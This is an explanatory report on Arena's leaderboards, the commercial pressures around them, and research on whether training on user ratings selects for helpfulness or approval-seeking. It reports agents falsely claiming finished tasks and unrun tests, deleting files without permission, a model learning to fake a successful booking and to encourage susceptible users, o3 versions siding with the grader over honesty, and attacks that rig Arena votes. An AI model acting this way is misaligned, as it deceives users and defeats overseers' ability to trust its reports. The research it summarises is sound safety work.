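Three days after the release, Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

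A drop of 30 places suggests that tuning for conversation can make a large difference on Arena, and developers who downloaded Maverick got a version without that tuning. However, ranks exaggerate differences when ratings are close, and Meta did not explain everything that separated the two versions.

Arena now requires the developer of an early-release model to confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the versions differ. The rule protects people who choose a model by its rank. It also gives a lab that wants a high rank a reason to release to the public the version it tuned for Arena's voters.

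The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt for a public model, so they could adjust its answers on Arena without retraining it. By October, Arena had removed the sentence allowing this.

Labs also seem to value first place for its own sake. Google's Gemini took the top position on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini regained the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues argued that the companies were probably testing several variants at once, because building a new model takes longer than a day. Besides its anonymous trial of GPT-4o, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Arena under the name "summit", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

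Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the leaderboard. In a 2025 announcement by LMArena, Bucky Moore, a partner at one of Arena's investors, said LMArena's signal was indispensable to "how frontier labs improve their products". Moore had a financial interest in this being true. Labs could easily make leaderboard position an internal goal, but the public evidence doesn't show how often teams set a target rating and change a model's training to reach it.

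### How many votes does it take to cheat?

Voters can cheat if they recognise which model wrote an answer. In 2025, Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could identify the model more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation of Arena, about a thousand votes were then enough to move a chosen model up or down the rankings.

Min and colleagues reduced the number of votes needed to hundreds that same year, in experiments with about 1.7 million past votes. Their attacker also voted in comparisons that did not include the chosen model. Because the ratings depend on one another, a vote against a competitor can still help the chosen model. An attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared would have to skip about 99% of comparisons.

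Careless voters can also distort the ranking. Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that models could move by up to five places if a tenth of votes were low-quality.

None of these studies found a company cheating on the live site. Arena already had some protection against bots and limits on how fast people could vote, and Huang and colleagues worked with its developers to add more. A thousand false votes would barely affect a reward model trained on millions. They could matter much more to a new model that Arena lists after its first thousand votes, or to a lab using an early rating to choose between two variants.

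### Ranking agents by their work

In June 2026, Arena began to rank agents without asking anyone to compare two answers. People bring tasks such as writing code or researching a topic, and the site randomly assigns a model to each session. Arena described five signals in the original ranking:

| Signal | What improves the score | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is "approve" | The user |
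| Praise or complaint | The user praises the work more often than they complain | The user |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | The user |
| Bash recovery | The agent soon runs a working command after one fails | The computer |
| Tool hallucination | The agent does not call tools that don't exist | The computer |

Random assignment gives each model similar tasks and users on average, so Arena can estimate a model's effect by subtracting the average result across all models from that model's result. If users confirm success in 70% of one model's tasks and the average is 62%, the effect is eight percentage points. Arena does this for each signal, then averages the effects.

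This is a better test of usefulness than a vote on two replies. The user has a job to finish, can watch the agent deal with mistakes, and may try out the result before approving it. But three of the five signals still depend on the user's approval. Arena found that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as complete, which it calls bluffing. A user who doesn't notice may click "approve" and thank the agent.

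Flattery doesn't affect the computer's signals, but agents may be able to exploit them in other ways. Arena measured bash recovery by counting how many commands an agent needed after an error before one worked. An agent could improve its score by running a trivial command, such as listing the files in a folder, after each error. If a developer used this signal as a reward, the agent might learn to do this during reinforcement learning, just as Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls to avoid a penalty.

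Arena revised its signals in November. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) used more than a million sessions to rank 69 models on a combination of task completion, praise and complaints, steerability, and reliability with commands. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points but was slightly behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 on task completion alone (1,338 to 1,346). Fable's overall lead must therefore have come from the other signals, two of which measure how users react. Someone who cares only about task completion might choose a different model from the index's leader.

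When leaderboard visitors can use the software a model has built, their votes reward at least some improvements in how it works. In November 2026, Arena's researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward from an AI agent that operated the applications it built. The model's rating rose by 50 Arena points, enough to win about 57% of comparisons with a model at its previous rating.

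### What the Alignment Index adds

Arena launched its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026 to measure how closely agents follow people's intentions. It compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the index covers unrequested actions, misattributed statements, and false claims that a task is finished.

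An approval score can miss or even reward an agent's false claims about its work. Suppose an agent says it ran 20 tests and all of them passed, when it ran none. The user may approve that work at once but complain when an honest agent reports two failures. A measure that compares the agent's claim with the record of commands it ran can penalise the false report.

Early results suggest that the index measures something different from coding performance. Several OpenAI models were near the top on the index, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the coding ranking by a wide margin. This is weak evidence because the dates, tasks and possibly the versions of Fable differed.

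Arena reported that newer models tended to score better, but that even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. A ranking can show which models do this less often, but the absolute rate matters more to someone about to give an agent access to their files.

Labs could also train on the index, which carries the same risk as training on any automatic score. If the detector missed deletions inside a long script, training might not reduce them and might even make them more common.

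### When labs pay the body that ranks them

In September 2025, Arena introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other companies detailed results from Arena's users and samples of the underlying feedback. Annualised revenue reached $30 million by January 2026 and $100 million by June. Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. In October, Arena raised $200 million from investors at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

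Arena therefore has a financial reason to please some of the companies it ranks. No public evidence shows that it has changed a rating for a customer, and doing so could lose it business, because labs have little reason to pay for ratings that nobody trusts. Arena has published its ranking software, so outsiders can check the calculations on the votes it releases. In 2025, it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard. Under its current policy, it promises only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform", which could still include all those votes.

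Arena's customers could more easily influence its rules. A limit of three private model variants would help small developers but take a useful test away from large ones. Arena has to weigh fairness to companies that pay nothing against the wishes of those that supply much of its income.

The paid service can also affect the ranking without favouritism. A lab that buys detailed feedback learns more about what Arena's visitors like. If it trains its next model accordingly, visitors may prefer that model and honestly vote it higher. A smaller lab with an equally capable model but no such feedback would then rank lower.

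Arena also has its own product in the competition, a router called Max that sends each prompt to the model it predicts will do best. In October 2026, Arena advertised that Max performed as well as leading models on Agent Arena at 37% lower cost. Arena itself had chosen the signals and calculated the scores used in that advertisement.

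## How strongly can these signals select a model's goals?

A vote on Arena, a side-by-side choice in ChatGPT and a heart on Meta AI each carry little information, but companies collect them by the million. "Goal" here means whatever a model's behaviour works towards across many situations, including ones its training did not cover. User signals can select a goal only if they carry enough information to distinguish it from other goals and if models with different goals earn different ratings.

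### How much information a rating carries

A comparison is a yes/no choice, so it carries at most one bit of information, and mistakes reduce this quickly. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the limit is:

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If 30% of labels are wrong, each comparison provides at most about 0.12 bits, so a developer needs more than eight to match one flawless comparison. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's raters suggests that each was wrong about 16% of the time, which gives a limit of 0.37 bits per comparison.

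Hearts carry much less information. If 0.1% of messages get a heart, hearts provide at most about 0.011 bits per message on average. A heart carries about ten bits, but 999 of every 1,000 messages don't get one, and those carry almost no information.

Even 0.011 bits is an overestimate, because much of the variation in hearts has nothing to do with the answer. In Meta's A/B test, the stronger heart reward raised hearts from 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Someone guessing from hearts alone which of the two models wrote a message would get about 0.000012 bits of information per message, or one bit per 80,000 messages.

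The volume of comparisons makes up for this. If ChatGPT collects two million comparisons a day and 30% of the labels are wrong, those comparisons can convey at most about 240,000 bits a day. Choosing the best of eight candidates in each of GPT-4o's five major updates would have supplied at most 15 bits in a year. Singling out one model from a million takes about 20 bits, which 170 noisy comparisons could supply in theory. Real training needs far more comparisons, because many repeat what earlier ones showed and users are choosing between answers, not goals. Still, a company with this much data has plenty of information about what people like.

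### Why volume does not cure a tilt

More data reduces random error but not bias. If users pick an answer with headings 55% of the time over an equally good one without them, a developer who reads that 55% as a measure of quality is wrong by five percentage points. The table combines this bias with random error, giving a total error of √(5² + random error²).

| Comparisons | Random error (one standard error) | Typical total error |
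|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 7.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 5.0 points |

With 100 comparisons, the tilt is the same size as one standard error, and the plain answer has about a one in six chance of winning more of them. With 10,000, the tilt is ten standard errors, so the reward model will almost certainly learn to score headings higher. Collecting even more comparisons makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

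Reinforcement learning can then amplify a small preference. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55% preference for headings over plain text corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. If the model starts out using headings in half of its answers and the drift penalty has a strength of 0.1, training to the optimum would make headings e², or 7.4, times as likely as plain text, so the model would use them in 88% of its answers.

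A large dataset helps a developer who already suspects a tilt to correct it accurately. But to find out that the tilt is a mistake, the developer needs other evidence, such as whether people who got headings completed their task more often.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model adds its own errors to those in the ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) is the classic study of what happens when a language model is trained hard against a reward model with such errors. Having people judge outputs from every stage of many training runs would have required too many labels, so the study used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters.

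The team trained other reward models on the gold model's judgments, optimised language models against these imitations, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the imitation's score improved. This effect, called over-optimisation, can occur with reinforcement learning and also when a developer picks the best-scoring of many answers.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows a simple curve:

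gold score = d × (a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the drift from the starting model, while a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.4 for b, the gold score peaks at a drift of about 20 and returns to its starting value at about 148. Spread over a 200-word answer, a drift of 20 makes each word only about 10% more likely, on average, than it was under the starting model.

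The problem also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits their results well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Adding a correction for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

It is less clear how much extra data helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect. This uncertainty matters for research on user signals because their main advantage is their number.

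These experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth. When a company trains on user signals, its reward model may mispredict what users like, and users may like things that do not serve them. Fresh data and A/B tests can reveal the reward model's errors, as they did when version 12 of Meta's characters scored very well but people chatted less. They cannot reveal that users are choosing badly, which is why OpenAI's A/B test did not flag a problem with HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

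### The case that users keep a model helpful

There is a good argument that pressure from users keeps a model's goals close to helpfulness. Users bring very different problems, and few tricks work on all of them. A warm goodbye may get a heart reaction after a friendly chat, but it will annoy someone waiting for a spreadsheet formula. Solving the problem pleases nearly everyone, so training that averages over millions of requests should favor helpfulness.

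Users also quickly penalize failures they can see. A programmer whose code crashes may complain within a minute, and Cursor can train a new version of its agent on that complaint the same day. A model that often fails at what people ask has little chance of keeping high ratings, even if its tone is pleasant.

Automatic graders can be much less demanding than people. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares a sandbox, where a program checks only whether an agent finished its task, with settings where people decide whether to reward the agent. An agent that met a deadline by deleting a colleague's files would get full marks in the sandbox, but a customer who noticed would probably give the next job to a different agent. People's reactions can thus teach a model how to weigh one consideration against another without anyone writing the rules down.

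These signals select for appropriate conduct only as far as people reward it. The mathematics in *Alignment by Socialization* uses a "reward frequency", which records how often each action earns a reward in each situation but not who gave the reward or why. If customers reward an agent for a confident false report as often as for a true one, selection favors neither kind of report.

A related forum note, *Puria's Shortform* (2026), suggests that models tend to follow automatic graders to the letter but try harder to infer what people mean when a person is judging. If so, training on human reactions may preserve a habit of inferring intent that training on automatic tests would weaken. The note cites several informal studies, but its author presents the argument as a sketch and stresses how little anyone knows about models' motivations.

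### Same ratings, different goals

The main objection is that people can rate only what they see. A model that aims to help and a model that aims for approval will give the same answer whenever the most useful answer is also the most popular. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar problem in a video game, where an agent rewarded for collecting a coin had learned to run to the right. Running to the right and seeking the coin looked the same as long as the coin was on the right.

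Reinforcement learning cannot separate two dispositions that earn equal scores. If 90% of a model's answers come from a disposition to help and 10% from a disposition to seek approval, training at the optimum multiplies both by the same factor, so the split stays at 90 to 10. The starting model then matters more than the ratings. In real training it may matter even more, because a disposition that starts out common is reinforced more often. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes such "rich-get-richer" effects in a simplified mathematical model.

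The two dispositions score differently only when a less useful answer is more popular, and in those cases approval-seeking scores higher. For example, a flattering answer might score 0.2 higher than a frank one on five out of 100 requests. An approval-seeking model would then score only 0.01 higher per request on average. But with a drift penalty of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of flattery by 7.4 on those five requests.

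A model that is frank 95 times out of 100 is still mostly helpful, and it might learn the other five cases as isolated exceptions, depending on how it generalises. However, the exceptions will probably be concentrated in the answers users find hardest to judge, such as advice about their own relationships or an agent's report that it has finished a long task.

### Two susceptible users in a hundred

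*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when its only reward is users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make thumbs-up answers more likely and thumbs-down answers less likely, then started another round with the updated model.

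In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to give it. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds.

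The researchers then changed the drugs-and-theft conversations so that most users were sensible and only 2% rewarded encouragement. Background text described this 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice, even when the text gave a less direct clue than calling them gullible.

A small group can have this effect because the model can recognise its members. Suppose encouragement raises satisfaction among the susceptible 2% of users from 40% to 90%. Average satisfaction across all users rises by one percentage point, but it rises by 50 points in the conversations where the model changes its behaviour. An A/B test would show a slight improvement and so favour the manipulative model.

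Standard safety tests also did not detect the change: the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Models' own explanations were also poor evidence. When the researchers let a model trained with 10% susceptible users reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The set-up differs from commercial training in ways that probably exaggerate the effect:

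- The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward particular kinds of answer, and nobody knows how many real people would do so.
- Every conversation produced a rating, whereas Meta AI users give hearts to one message in a thousand. In a set of 100,000 hearts, a 2% group would supply about 2,000 if its members gave hearts as often as others.
- Thumbs were the only reward, while companies mix them with judgments of accuracy and safety.

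Some differences point the other way. If the susceptible 2% of users rate five times as often as others, they supply 9% of the ratings. A chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations may also have far more information about a user than a few lines of background text. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no such information about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

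The experiment therefore shows that thumbs ratings can select for targeted manipulation, but not how often they do so in a commercial product. The closest evidence from real users is the study of Claude's rated conversations, in which potentially disempowering exchanges received an unusually high share of thumbs-up ratings. The simulation depends on this kind of rating pattern, but the study does not prove that any company's model has learned from it.

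### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to distinguish the two kinds of goal. If a model follows what it believes its grader wants, changing that belief should change its behaviour, even when users want something else.

The researchers began with harmless differences in programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style and users preferred the other. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers checked whose preference each followed.

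The method requires the grader and users to have conflicting tastes. In early trials, the documents described only one party's taste, and models assumed that others shared it, so a model that switched styles could have been trying to please the user. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right target each time in a set of short programming tasks.

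They then applied it to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that developed the model's abilities without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average over 14 sets of programming tasks. Their preference between users and OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

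| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late version. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late version was more honest than the early one. Anyone who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that training had improved it.

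This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a goal other than helping the user. It is weaker evidence about user signals, because the grader in the documents was an automatic program that scored code. When a model is trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the user is the grader, and the conflict would be between what users approve of and what is good for them. One could adapt the experiment by teaching two copies of a chatbot opposite beliefs about whether users reward flattery, while teaching both that flattery harms users.

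Commercial models also get safety training, which the o3 versions lacked. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. They suggest that a model may rely on simple habits to satisfy users in ordinary chat, but may reason explicitly about graders when programming.

The result may not hold for every model, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and did not find the effect. This suggests that siding with the grader depends on how much or what kind of training a model gets. It does not refute the original finding, because this was a project from a training course and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways.

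### Does variety help?

Defenders of user signals expect the variety of people's requests to eliminate tricks. Recent theory suggests that this variety can also favour a model that works out what its grader wants.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

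Training on more kinds of task plausibly favors strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work on only one kind. If a developer can run 100,000 practice attempts and splits them evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 10,000 attempts in which to develop. With 1,000 kinds, it has only 100. A strategy that works on every kind can develop over all 100,000 attempts in both cases, as long as what the model learns on one task carries over to the others.

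*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a simpler model, gives the conditions. Thinking about the grader must raise the score on average, and the skill of doing so must transfer between tasks at least as well as ordinary task skills do. In the post's simulations, a model that rarely thought about reward at the start could still come to do so routinely if the tasks were varied enough.

The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. For example, it assumes that a model that gets better at doing a task directly does not also get better at it when thinking about reward. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks but is not a form of reward-seeking. The same is true of listening carefully to what a user wants. Training on varied tasks favours general traits, which include helpfulness as well as reward-seeking.

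User signals are about as varied as training data can be, so they should strengthen broad dispositions but do little to sustain narrow tricks. This supports half of the defenders' argument. Whether training on them favors a disposition to help or a disposition to please depends on whether the model gets higher ratings by thinking about approval. Thinking about approval adds nothing when a request has one clearly right answer, but it may add a lot when a user asks for feedback on a poem.

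No public experiment has tested this prediction on a product's user ratings. The evidence on whether models side with graders comes mainly from programming, where tests often give a model clear clues about how it will be scored. A chatbot user who may not rate the response at all gives far fewer clues, so a model trained mostly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might learn a pleasing manner without representing the idea of a rating.

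### Can other rewards correct the aim?

Companies mix user signals with other rewards, so an accuracy check could cancel the advantage of pleasing users. Suppose an agent gains 0.3 in user approval by falsely reporting that it ran its tests, and an automatic check deducts 1 whenever it catches a false report. If the check catches more than 30% of them, honesty gets a higher reward on average. But if the agent can recognise which false reports the check will catch, it gets the highest reward by lying only in the others.

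Williams and colleagues saw something like this when they had a language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed. They also tried mixing in standard safety examples. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell only slightly, while the model's scores on public safety tests improved. A company relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

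A reward with no connection to approval can even make a model more deferential. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how a trait spreads when the reward doesn't target it:

change in the trait's average level = covariance of w and the trait

Here w is the factor by which an update changes an answer's probability. If 20% of answers contain a compliment, and an update makes those answers 1.1 times as likely and the rest 0.975 times as likely, the covariance is 0.02 and the share of answers with a compliment rises to 22%. The increase is the same whether the compliments earned the reward or just tended to appear in answers that were good for other reasons. Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to describe natural selection.

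Soubki and colleagues tested it on a very small language model that solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a hint from the user about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model was right. In some of the runs where the hints were right at least half the time, the model became more easily swayed by wrong hints. This is because deferring to the user can raise the model's score, for example when it can solve 60% of problems by itself and the hints are right 90% of the time.

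Real users are often right about their own work, so rewarding a chatbot for correct answers could also bias it towards agreeing with them. A developer can counter this bias by including many training prompts in which the user is confidently mistaken, since rewards for accuracy correct it only if agreeing with the user leads to a lower reward.

Developers can also directly reward the qualities they want. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (OpenAI, 2026) trained a model on realistic scenarios that called for traits such as truthfulness, and the model's scores improved on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The traits improved in subject areas outside the training scenarios, and the model better resisted prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona.

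Samyani and Jozdien's main runs used about 51,000 graded answers, roughly a hundredth as many as Meta's run with heart reactions, so a fairly small amount of well-aimed training can shift a model's behaviour across many tasks. But the same approach had much weaker effects on two other models. They suspect that their artificial scenarios were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

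A model that had learned to seek its grader's approval would also do well in such training, because a grader that rewards truthfulness gives it a reason to be truthful. A developer could check for this with the method Højmark and colleagues used on o3. The developer would teach one copy of the finished model that graders now prefer flattery, then see whether it still tells people what is wrong with their business plans.
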